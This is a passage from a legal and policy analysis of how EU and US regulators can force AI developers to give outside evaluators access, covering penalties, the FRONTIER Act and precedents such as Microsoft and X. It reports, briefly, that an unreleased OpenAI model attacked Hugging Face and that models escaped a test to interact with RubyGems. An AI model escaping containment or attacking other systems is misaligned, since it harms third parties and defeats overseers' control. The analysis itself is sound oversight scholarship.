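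The formal requests followed in late August. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The other concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name its recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wanted evidence of how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations.

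A regulator's right to information can put pressure on companies to give evaluators more access, even when that access is voluntary. A company can still choose whom it invites, but it must now tell the AI Office how much the evaluators could see and whether it acted on their advice. If its answers show that evaluators had little access, the AI Office has grounds to ask for more information or, if it still cannot judge whether the company is complying, to evaluate the model itself.

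Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. She said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on a Euronews report. The AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these letters were part of the August requests or came later.

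None of these accounts describes an evaluation under Article 92, perhaps because little time has passed since August. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's rules for the largest platforms taking effect, but Christoph notes that its early proceedings led to no fines in the first year. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who argues that information requests are not enough to enforce the Act. Soares also quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and says that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

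### A model that does harm before its release

OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission clearly holds the right of access, and the purpose of access is also clear, because an attack on another company is evidence of systemic risk. The dispute is over whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised about the Commission's inquiry.

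The case against the Commission starts with the wording of the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Another provision puts testing and development before release outside the Act altogether. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

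The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Other parts of the Act support this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The preamble exempts models used purely internally only if that use does not affect people's rights. The Commission has already acted on its reading by acknowledging that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

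The exclusion for testing does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. That exception may not cover the attack, because the phrase normally describes a trial that a company plans outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned the attack.

A request for information probably has a firmer basis than a request for access. OpenAI has other models on the European market and owes duties for them, so the AI Office can ask how the company tests and contains its models and use the July attack as evidence. To demand access to the unreleased model, the Office would have to win the argument about the definition. The demand might also come too late, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model by the time METR's team asked to query it. The power to take a model off the market is of little use if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College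 Dublin, makes a similar point to Soares about models in general, that a provider can say it has shut one down and is using another.

### State law in the United States

No federal statute gives American regulators a general right to evaluate AI models, and the main state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to undergo independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

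Illinois went further in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. As under Article 37 of the DSA, the company chooses the auditor and the audit checks compliance. An audit could confirm that a developer had followed its own safety plan even if the plan was poor.

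### Bills in Congress

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a bill that tries to deal with that weakness. The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two rights of access.

The more limited right would belong to an auditor. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire one every year to check whether they had followed their published safety framework. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems the audit reasonably required. The developer could insist on review at its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

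Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its dangers. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would have to report at least every six months and disclose any significant limit on what it saw. The department could also order an extra assessment, for example to reproduce a finding or after a serious incident.

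These provisions give the verifier the right to examine the developer's systems, and give the government the verifier's report and supporting materials. The developer would still choose its verifier, as a platform chooses its auditor under the DSA, but only from organisations that had satisfied the department that they were independent of the AI industry. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a reason to look for faults that a hired auditor might prefer to overlook.

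The bill expressly extends the verifier's work to risks from a developer's internal use of its models. This would avoid much of the European argument about the Hugging Face attack, although there could still be a dispute over whether testing an experimental model counts as internal use. A developer that broke the access duty would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more direct approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to participate before deploying an advanced model. The department itself would hold the right of access. It could request code, training data and weights, whereas Article 92 of the AI Act does not mention weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million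 for each day of a violation, the same amount that the FRONTIER Act sets as a maximum.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). His fellow sponsor Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may advance it without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

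Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. If they lapse, supporters would have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. President Trump, whose June order disclaimed any power to license AI models, could still veto them.

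## Fines and periodic penalty payments

A company that refuses a lawful demand for access may face two kinds of financial penalty. A *fine* is a single sum that punishes a past breach. A *periodic penalty payment* grows each day the company disobeys an order.

Suppose a regulator orders a company to open its system by a certain date and the company does so 90 days late. If the regulator imposes a fine, it sets the amount afterwards, based on how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted. If the order carried a penalty of €1 million for each day of delay, the company owes €90 million, but it would have owed only €10 million if it had opened the system ten days late.

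The prospect of a fine or a daily penalty may persuade a company not to refuse access in the first place. Once it has refused and paid a fine, opening the system does not recover the money, although the company may fear another fine. Under a daily penalty, each further day of refusal adds to what the company owes, so it still has a reason to open the system.

### Daily penalties for AI systems

The AI Office can impose daily penalties on the companies whose AI systems it alone supervises, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. The power is in Article 75c(5) of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026. The AI Office can use it to make a company:

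1. submit to an investigation;
2. answer a request for information that the Office has made by binding decision;
3. submit to an inspection that the Office has ordered;
4. give correct or complete answers during that inspection;
5. take corrective action, such as withdrawing a product;
6. keep commitments that the Office has made binding;
7. obey a decision that finds the company in breach of the Act.

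The AI Office sets the day on which the penalty starts, and the amount must be "effective and proportionate". The upper limit is badly worded. The daily penalty may not exceed "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. Read literally, the turnover limit would let the Office charge a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion up to €500 million a day, which would use up a year's turnover in 20 days. If "average daily" also applies to turnover, the limit for the same company is 5% of €27.4 million, or about €1.37 million a day.

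Other European laws support the lower figure. The DSA has the same clumsy phrase in its rule for the largest platforms, so the drafters of the AI Act probably copied it. But the DSA's limit on penalties imposed by national regulators refers to "average daily worldwide turnover or income" (Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces both rules). The Irish law that applies this limit, the *Digital Services Act 2024* (Irish Statute Book, 2024), has "average daily income or turnover". The Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest technology companies treat competitors and business users, sets its limit at 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. A penalty of €500 million a day would also be hard to call proportionate, so a court would almost certainly choose the lower figure.

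The mention of turnover is also useful because several AI developers spend more than they earn. If "income" meant profit, a limit based on income alone would protect them from any daily penalty.

For now, the AI Office has few duties to enforce in this way, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It can investigate prohibited uses, which since 2 December 2026 have included making sexual images of people without their consent. It can also enforce the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the delay to the high-risk rules did not affect those duties, which began in August.

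### Whether a daily penalty can enforce an order to open a system

An order under Article 75a(6) is the most obvious way to secure an evaluator's access to an AI system, but it is not named in the list of seven items that a daily penalty can enforce. Article 75c expressly provides for a fine if a company disobeys the order. The Office can also impose a daily penalty only if the order fits one of the seven items.

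The most direct argument for penalising a company that refuses to open its system is that it is refusing to "submit to an investigation". But the list names requests for information and inspections separately, although they are also parts of an investigation. If the first item covered every investigative step, the next three would be unnecessary. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly, because a company should be able to tell in advance what it may be penalised for.

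The AI Office could instead present its demand as a request for information. Its binding decisions under Article 75a(3) can cover documents, datasets and source code, so it has a good case for a daily penalty if a company withholds any of these. A live connection to a working system is harder to describe as information. The Office could order the company to run the tests itself and hand over the results, but the company would then be doing the evaluation.

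The safest route is to wait for a decision that the company has broken the Act, order it to open the system as the remedy, and attach the daily penalty to that decision. But the AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings, hear its reply, give it access to the file and allow it a reasonable period to comply. The penalty would start only after these steps, perhaps months after the refusal.

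The lawmakers could easily have avoided the problem. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* shows that the Digital Markets Act expressly allows daily penalties to secure access to data and algorithms. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows that the decision demanding access can itself "indicate or impose" the penalty, so the Commission does not need to establish a breach of the company's main duties first. The AI Act's drafters seem to have followed the DSA instead. The DSA's power to order access to databases and algorithms, in the text that Prighter reproduces, closely resembles Article 75a(6), and the DSA also omits that power from its list of grounds for daily penalties.

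A company could argue from this contrast that the omission was deliberate, and the wording favours that reading. The AI Office could reply that lawmakers cannot have meant to give more force to a request for documents than to an order to open the system itself, a reading that the law's purpose favours. Until a court decides, the Office would be wise to demand as much as it can through requests for information, and to begin the slower procedure as soon as a company refuses live access.

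### Fines for refusing access

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* sets out the AI Act's three main levels of fine for AI systems. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure in each pair applies to large companies and the lower one to small and mid-sized ones.

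A company that disobeys an order to give access to its system can face the 3% fine. If it gives false information in response to a request, the stated maximum is 1%. An evasive answer could therefore cost less than an open refusal, although evasion can do more harm because the AI Office may not notice it. The Office could argue that a false or incomplete answer also disobeys the decision that demanded it, so the higher maximum should apply.

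Article 101 governs fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, refusing to provide information, giving misleading information, disobeying a measure or failing to give access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

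The Commission's powers do not yet apply equally to every model. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 101 does not expressly allow daily penalties, but it mentions them. After the grounds for a fine, it lists what the European Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 also uses the term in its rules on time limits for imposing and collecting penalties.

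Despite these mentions, the stronger argument is that the power does not exist. When the European Union grants a power to impose daily penalties, as in the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and Article 75c, it lists what the penalty can enforce and sets an upper limit. Article 101 does neither. The implementing regulation cannot fill the gap, because Article 101 authorises the Commission to use it only to settle procedure, and the regulation's introduction describes the power as one to impose fines. The mentions could still support the opposite view, since lawmakers would hardly explain how to calculate a penalty that nobody could impose.

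Lawyers who have summarised the rules read them the same way. Freshfields and the Future of Life Institute list only fines for models. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described the draft regulation as governing proceedings that may lead to fines. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* does mention daily penalties, but among the AI Office's new powers over certain AI systems. The most likely explanation is that the words in Article 101 are left over from an earlier draft or from another law. Lawmakers could have settled the matter when they added daily penalties for systems in July 2026, but they did not change Article 101.

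The AI Office can therefore probably charge OpenAI by the day for disobeying certain decisions about ChatGPT, but not for refusing access to the model inside it. To reduce this problem, the Office could request access again after each refusal and seek a new fine each time, although every fine requires its own procedure and a company would argue that it was paying twice for one refusal. The Office could also use its powers over the product to learn about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of what it collects to the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include supervising models. Using its product powers would not help with a developer that sells only a model, because the Office would have no product to investigate.

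### Interim measures and withdrawal from the market

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can put pressure on a company without a financial penalty by ordering *interim measures*, which are temporary orders made before it reaches a final conclusion. These measures can keep a model off the European market even before the Commission opens formal proceedings.

The Commission must show that the matter is urgent, that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that, on the evidence, the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A refusal of access could count as the apparent breach, but it would not show that the model was dangerous. Because the provider has refused the evaluation that might have shown this, the Commission would need other evidence of danger, such as an earlier incident or a report from a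 customer.

A company could also question whether the power is valid. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, relying on articles of the Act that authorise the Commission to settle the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Preventing the sale of a model goes well beyond such arrangements. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the regulation only explains how to use that power in an emergency.

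Article 93 also covers withdrawal and recall, which the Act defines for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping further supply of a system, and recall means getting it back from the businesses using it or disabling it, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The highest daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover. A company that earns more than 5% of its turnover in the Union would therefore lose more in sales by withdrawing than it would pay in penalties. For example, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, 20% of it from the Union, would lose about €5.5 million in sales a day, four times the highest penalty. Measured in profit, the threshold is higher, because a company that stops serving customers also saves the cost of serving them.

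The threat of withdrawal is less credible than these figures suggest. Withdrawal would also take the product away from European hospitals, software firms and schools that rely on it, and they would complain to the Commission, not the company. It would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, since copies would remain in use. It also would not produce an evaluation, because the company could accept the loss of the European market and still refuse outside access to its model.

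### When the daily penalty overtakes the fine

The AI Office can impose both a fine and a daily penalty for one refusal involving a system it supervises. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €10 billion and the Office sets both at the maximum.

The fine is 3% of €10 billion, or €300 million. The daily penalty is 5% of the average daily turnover:

0.05 × (€10 billion ÷ 365) = about €1.37 million

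At this daily amount, the penalties would add up to the €300 million fine after 219 days and exceed it from then on.

The result does not depend on the company's size, provided its turnover is at least €500 million, because turnover cancels out:

(0.03 × turnover) ÷ (0.05 × turnover ÷ 365) = 0.6 × 365 = 219 days

When turnover is below €500 million, 3% of it is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine for a company that does not qualify as small or mid-sized is the fixed €15 million. The daily penalty still falls with turnover, so the accumulated penalties take longer to reach that maximum.

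| Annual turnover | Highest fine | Highest daily penalty | Days until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250 million | €15 million | €34,000 | 438 |
| €500 million | €15 million | €68,000 | 219 |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €1.37 million | 219 |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €13.7 million | 219 |

In a dispute lasting a few weeks, the fine is the larger threat. After 30 days, the daily penalties for the company with €10 billion in turnover total €41 million. They exceed the fine only if the company holds out for more than seven months after they start.

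### The refuser's calculation

A company that considers only money will compare what it gains from each day of delay with what it expects to pay for that day. The expected payment is the daily penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator will ever collect it. Refusal pays if:

daily gain > daily penalty × chance of collection

The gain from refusing access might be the profit from a product that a bad evaluation would force the company to change, or the advantage of keeping a design secret for longer. Suppose it is worth €1 million a day to the company with a turnover of €10 billion. If collection is certain, refusal costs €1.37 million a day, so the company is better off opening its system. If the chance of collection is only 60%, the expected cost falls to about €820,000 a day, and the company is better off refusing. It breaks even when the chance is 73%.

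This assumes that the penalty runs from the first day of the refusal, but it can't start until the regulator has adopted a decision. If the company refuses for 500 days and the regulator needs 300 of them to reach that decision, the company gains €500 million from the delay and pays €274 million in penalties for the remaining 200. Refusing is therefore profitable even if the regulator is certain to collect. Averaged over the whole refusal, the penalty falls from €1.37 million to about €550,000 a day.

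Adding the maximum fine of €300 million raises the cost to €574 million, so the company would lose €74 million by refusing. But if it believes the chance of paying is less than about 87%, refusing is again the better choice. A regulator that can use both sanctions is much better placed than one that can use only one, and how quickly it acts matters as much as the size of either sanction.

The procedure lets a company take more time at many points. In a case about a model, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, up from 14 in the draft, according to CMS. The Commission can extend that deadline. The company can then see the Commission's file, in some cases through outside lawyers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and can ask for more documents or for more people to see them. These steps are justified because a company facing a fine of hundreds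 of millions of euros should know the evidence against it.

A company cannot easily avoid a fine by waiting for the case to expire. The Commission has five years to impose one, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. Each formal step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and the period is paused while a case is before the Court of Justice. These rules help the Commission collect the money, but they do not bring the evaluation forward. By the time the company pays, it may have replaced the model that the evaluator wanted to test.

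Companies consider more than money. The AI Office must publish its decisions on penalties for AI systems and name the company, which could worry customers and investors. Some companies obey regulators because they think it is right or because their staff expect it. The financial calculation is most useful for predicting how a company will behave once it has decided to fight.

### Microsoft and the Commission

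The Commission's competition case against Microsoft was the longest test of daily penalties as a way to secure access. In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding information that rivals needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and gave the company 120 days to provide complete and accurate information on reasonable terms. Microsoft asked the European courts to suspend the order, and the Commission did not enforce it until a judge refused that request in December 2004.

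The fine did not secure the information. In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist whom Microsoft had suggested, as monitoring trustee to advise on whether the company was complying. In November it threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day from mid-December. Barrett examined Microsoft's technical documents and reported that programmers could not use them to build working software. Microsoft then offered rivals a licence to see some of its source code, but the Commission doubted that this could replace a proper specification.

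In July 2006 the Commission ordered Microsoft to pay €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, and raised the maximum for further delay to €3 million a day. The dispute then turned to Microsoft's prices. Microsoft had asked rivals for 2.98% of their revenue from the products concerned in return for the information, plus 3.87% for the related patents. In October 2007 it cut these charges to a one-off €10,000 for the information and 0.4% for an optional patent licence, and the Commission accepted that it had complied. In February 2008 the Commission ordered it to pay a further €899 million for 488 days of unreasonable prices. The European Union's General Court reduced this to €860 million in June 2012, because the Commission had told Microsoft in 2005 that it could keep some restrictions on sharing the information while an appeal was under way.

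The penalties came to €1.14 billion for 675 days, an average of about €1.7 million a day. But the original deadline had passed in the summer of 2004, about 1,190 days before Microsoft complied, and over that whole period the average was a little under €1 million a day. Microsoft's net income in its 2007 financial year was $14.1 billion, or about $39 million a day, so even €1.7 million a day was only around 6% of its profit. The Commission could have charged up to 5% of average daily turnover but charged less than 2%.

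It is hard to say how much the penalties achieved. Microsoft improved its documents and lowered its prices while the penalties were mounting, which the fine alone had not made it do. But it made the final price cut in October 2007, five weeks after the Court of First Instance, as the General Court was then called, rejected most of its appeal. Until then, Microsoft had some hope that the court would cancel the order and the penalties with it. The judgment raised the chance that the penalties would be collected to close to 100%. The timing suggests that losing the appeal mattered at least as much as the size of the daily penalty.

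The case also shows why an access order has to describe what the company must provide. Microsoft handed over thousands of pages that programmers could not use, then offered useful information at a price that rivals could not reasonably pay. An AI company could likewise offer a connection too slow for the tests, or access to a version that its customers never use. The implementing regulation lets the Commission guard against this, because an access decision must specify the technical means, the deadline and the parts of the model to be provided, which may include the weights. The decision can also set a minimum speed.

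### The ruling on the monitoring trustee

Microsoft won one part of its appeal, against the Commission's requirement that it accept a trustee with access to its documents, premises, staff and source code. The trustee could use this access without the Commission's involvement, for an unlimited time and at Microsoft's expense. This part of the ruling matters to anyone who wants to place an outside evaluator inside a company.

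The Court of First Instance annulled the requirement in September 2007. It accepted that the Commission could hire an expert to advise it, but held that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers under competition law to a private person to use independently and without limit in time. The court also found no legal basis for making Microsoft pay for the monitoring. The Commission later replaced the permanent trustee with technical consultants whom it called on when needed.

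The ruling depended on what the law allowed at the time, and the AI Act now allows more. The Act expressly provides for outside experts, and Article 75a lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that does not comply. No such rule covers model evaluations, so the Commission will probably have to pay for those itself. A company could still use the ruling to object if the Commission let an expert decide alone what to investigate and for how long.

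### Apple under the Digital Markets Act

The Commission has since been quicker to threaten daily penalties. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It gave Apple 60 days to comply, and the full decision provided for periodic penalties if Apple did not end the breach, according to PYMNTS. Apple changed its terms in June, as the deadline arrived.

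Apple acted within two months, whereas Microsoft had taken more than three years. The Commission had combined Apple's fine with a deadline and a warning of the consequences of missing it. Apple was changing its terms under protest, to comply with a law that sets out its duties, while appealing the fine. Its quick action did not settle whether it had obeyed the law, because the Commission still had to judge whether the new terms were good enough.

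### Clearview AI

The Commission could expect Microsoft and Apple to pay because both had large businesses in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, did not have a large business there. It copies photographs of people from the internet into a database and sells facial recognition searches, mainly to US police forces.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Clearview in November 2021 to stop collecting the photographs of people in France and to delete those it held. Clearview did not respond. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million, repeated the order and gave it two months to comply before a penalty of €100,000 a day, the highest French law allowed, would begin. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in 2023 the CNIL charged it €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the full rate.

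The Dutch authority announced in September 2024 that it had fined Clearview €30.5 million and ordered it to stop the violations. It capped the penalties for disobeying those orders at €5.1 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable and said the company had no place of business and no customers in the European Union. The authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

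The size of a penalty makes little difference to a company that believes the chance of collection is close to zero. Clearview had reason to believe this, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines and penalties, and it had little in Europe for a regulator to seize. The Dutch order was weaker still because its penalties were capped at €5.1 million. Once they reached that cap, Clearview would have owed nothing more for continuing to refuse, even if the authority could collect.

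Clearview did change its conduct under an American court's supervision. In 2022 it settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union brought under Illinois privacy law, and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide. The settlement did not give the European regulators everything they wanted, but Clearview had reason to comply because a judge in its own country could enforce it.

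The leading AI developers are closer to Microsoft's position than to Clearview's. They sell subscriptions across Europe and have subsidiaries there, so they have money a regulator can collect and a market to lose. Providers based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there before selling most general-purpose models, although the representative need not hold any of the company's money. Collection would be much harder from a developer that publishes a model's weights online, has no European office and earns nothing in Europe, even though its model could be in use throughout the Union.

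### Daily penalties from courts

Courts can also attach daily penalties to their orders, sometimes much faster than regulators do. In early 2023 an American court ordered Twitter, now X, to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. Twitter wanted to settle a dispute about secrecy first and missed the deadline. The judge imposed a penalty that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000.

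The sum was trivial for Twitter, but the penalty for the tenth day alone would have been $25.6 million, bringing the total to more than $51 million. A doubling penalty soon exceeds any gain from delay, so the court did not need to know what delay was worth to the company. The AI Act instead caps its daily penalty at 5% of average daily turnover, so a company can calculate in advance the most that a year of refusal would cost. The limit protects companies from ruin over a dispute about the law, but it also lets them treat the penalty as a cost of refusing.

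The American order was also easy to obey and to check, because it covered only specific data from a single account. An order to allow an evaluation covers much more, and the company may believe it has obeyed when the evaluator believes it has not. Doubling the penalty would be unfair while compliance was in doubt.

In 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from undressing people in images without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day the company disobeyed. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had sued over the sexual images people were making with Grok.

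This was an order to stop doing something, and outsiders can test compliance. Anyone with an account can ask Grok for a forbidden image and record the answer. Offlimits also has a reason to keep checking, because under Dutch law such a penalty goes to the party that won the order, whereas penalties that the AI Office collects go into the Union's general budget.

If Offlimits wanted to enforce the penalty in another member state, European rules would require the Dutch court to fix the final amount first. A penalty of €100,000 a day comes to €36.5 million a year, which a developer with billions of dollars to spend could afford if it thought the feature was worth keeping.

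An order to open a system to evaluators is much harder for outsiders to police. If a company gives an evaluator a weakened version of its model or leaves out some of the records, the public product will look the same, and the evaluator may not notice either. METR's team found the gap in its records only on a second visit. A daily penalty works best when somebody can tell on any given day whether the company is complying, and for access that usually requires a person inside who knows what the company should be showing.

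## Remedies that continue after the decision

After winning a dispute over access, a regulator usually needs the company to keep doing something, such as answering researchers' applications or letting an auditor back in the following year. A *continuing remedy* is a duty that lasts beyond the decision that imposes it. A daily penalty stops growing once the company obeys, but a continuing remedy requires the company to keep obeying, often for months or years, when fewer people are watching.

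How well this works depends on who checks the company's performance and what allows the regulator to return to the case. The main forms differ on both points:

| Form | Legal basis | Who checks | What brings the regulator back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to comply | AI Act, Article 75c | AI Office, helped by the company's own report | Disobedience |
| Binding commitment on a system | AI Act, Article 75b | AI Office | Changed facts, a broken promise or misleading information |
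| Binding commitment on a model | AI Act, Article 93(3) | AI Office | The article lists no grounds |
| Duty to keep records | AI Act, Article 75a(6) | AI Office, when it asks for the records | Missing records |
| Supervised action plan | Digital Services Act | European Commission, national regulators and an outside auditor | A plan that is inadequate or not carried out |
| Long consent order | US Federal Trade Commission Act | An outside assessor and the Federal Trade Commission | A breach, or a change in the facts, the law or the public interest |

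### Orders, commitments and records under the AI Act

An *order to comply* follows a finding that the company has broken the law. Under Article 75c, the AI Office gives the company a reasonable period to comply. The company must tell the Office what it intends to do and, later, what it did. The Office may appoint outside experts or auditors to check these reports, but the Act does not require it to.

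If the AI Office is investigating an AI system, the company can offer *binding commitments*, which are promises to make specific changes. The Office can make these promises legally binding and close the case, but it must reject promises that could not ensure compliance. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the Office can reopen the case if an important fact has changed, if the company breaks its promise, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

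Commitments could also allow daily penalties where orders do not, because the Act's list of grounds for these penalties includes binding commitments but omits orders to open a system. If OpenAI promised to give an outside evaluator a live connection to ChatGPT every three months, and the Office made the promise binding, it could impose a penalty on OpenAI for each day the connection was late. The Office would have to prove only that OpenAI had broken the promise, not that ChatGPT failed to comply with the Act. But the company has to offer the commitment, and one determined to keep evaluators out will not.

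Closing a case this way also means there is no official finding that the company broke the law, which customers or competitors might have used in court. It can be slow, too. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* shows that the Commission made Meta's promises on Facebook and Instagram binding on 30 November 2026, 13 months after its preliminary findings. Meta then had four more months to carry them out.

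The rule for models is weaker. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take measures to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The article does not specify when the Commission may reopen it. The Commission would probably argue that it closed the case because the provider made a promise, so it can reopen the case if the provider breaks that promise.

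It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider just for breaking such a promise. Article 101 allows a fine for disobeying a measure "requested under Article 93", and a company could argue that it offered the measure without any request. It would be safer for the Commission to request the same measure formally and fine the company if it refused, but this adds a step. A company could also argue that admitting evaluators does not reduce a risk, because a test only measures it. The Commission could answer that a company cannot reliably reduce a risk without measuring it.

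A *duty to keep records* protects later evaluations. Article 75a(6) allows the AI Office to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether a system complies. A company that deletes them could be fined up to 3% of turnover. A model's weights are stored as data, so the Office could argue that the company must also keep the version under investigation. But the stored weights are of little use to an evaluator unless the company also has to run the model.

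Articles 91 to 94, which govern investigations of models, contain no equivalent power. After the Hugging Face attack, an early order to keep the main model in working condition would have been more useful to METR than a fine two years later.

### The decision against X

The nearest precedent for making a company give outsiders continuing access is the Commission's case against X, formerly Twitter. That case was about platform data, such as posts and the number of people who saw them, and nobody asked to test an AI model.

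Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers who study systemic risks obtain data that is already public on a large platform. They need this right because collecting posts at scale requires automated programs, which platforms can block. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which must respond "without undue delay".

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a poor public archive of advertisements. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it as evidence of European censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

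The document shows how a company can refuse access without announcing a refusal. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X had no procedure for assessing applications during the first five months of the duty and approved nobody before 26 January 2024. By May 2024 it had approved 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission of only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants, but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions. It would ask for more detail on one point and then reject the application on another. The Commission treated a processing time of more than two months as undue delay.

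X also pointed rejected applicants towards its paid services. Anyone could buy access to its "Pro" interface, which lets programs collect posts, for $5,000 a month. Successful applicants received equivalent access for six months. They could collect up to one million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's former academic programme had allowed. X's terms banned researchers from scraping (collecting posts with their own software).

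The Commission concluded that a platform cannot use fees to restrict this research, reject people because they have no university post or live outside the Union, or ban eligible researchers from scraping. It also found the limit on volume too low. Marsh and Seiling report that the six-month limit on access was the only point on which it found no breach. The decision therefore does more to help researchers gain access than to help them keep it.

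The Commission addressed the decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Elon Musk, who controls them. It treated them as a single economic unit, an approach borrowed from competition law, so that X's owners would be responsible along with the subsidiary.

### The action plan

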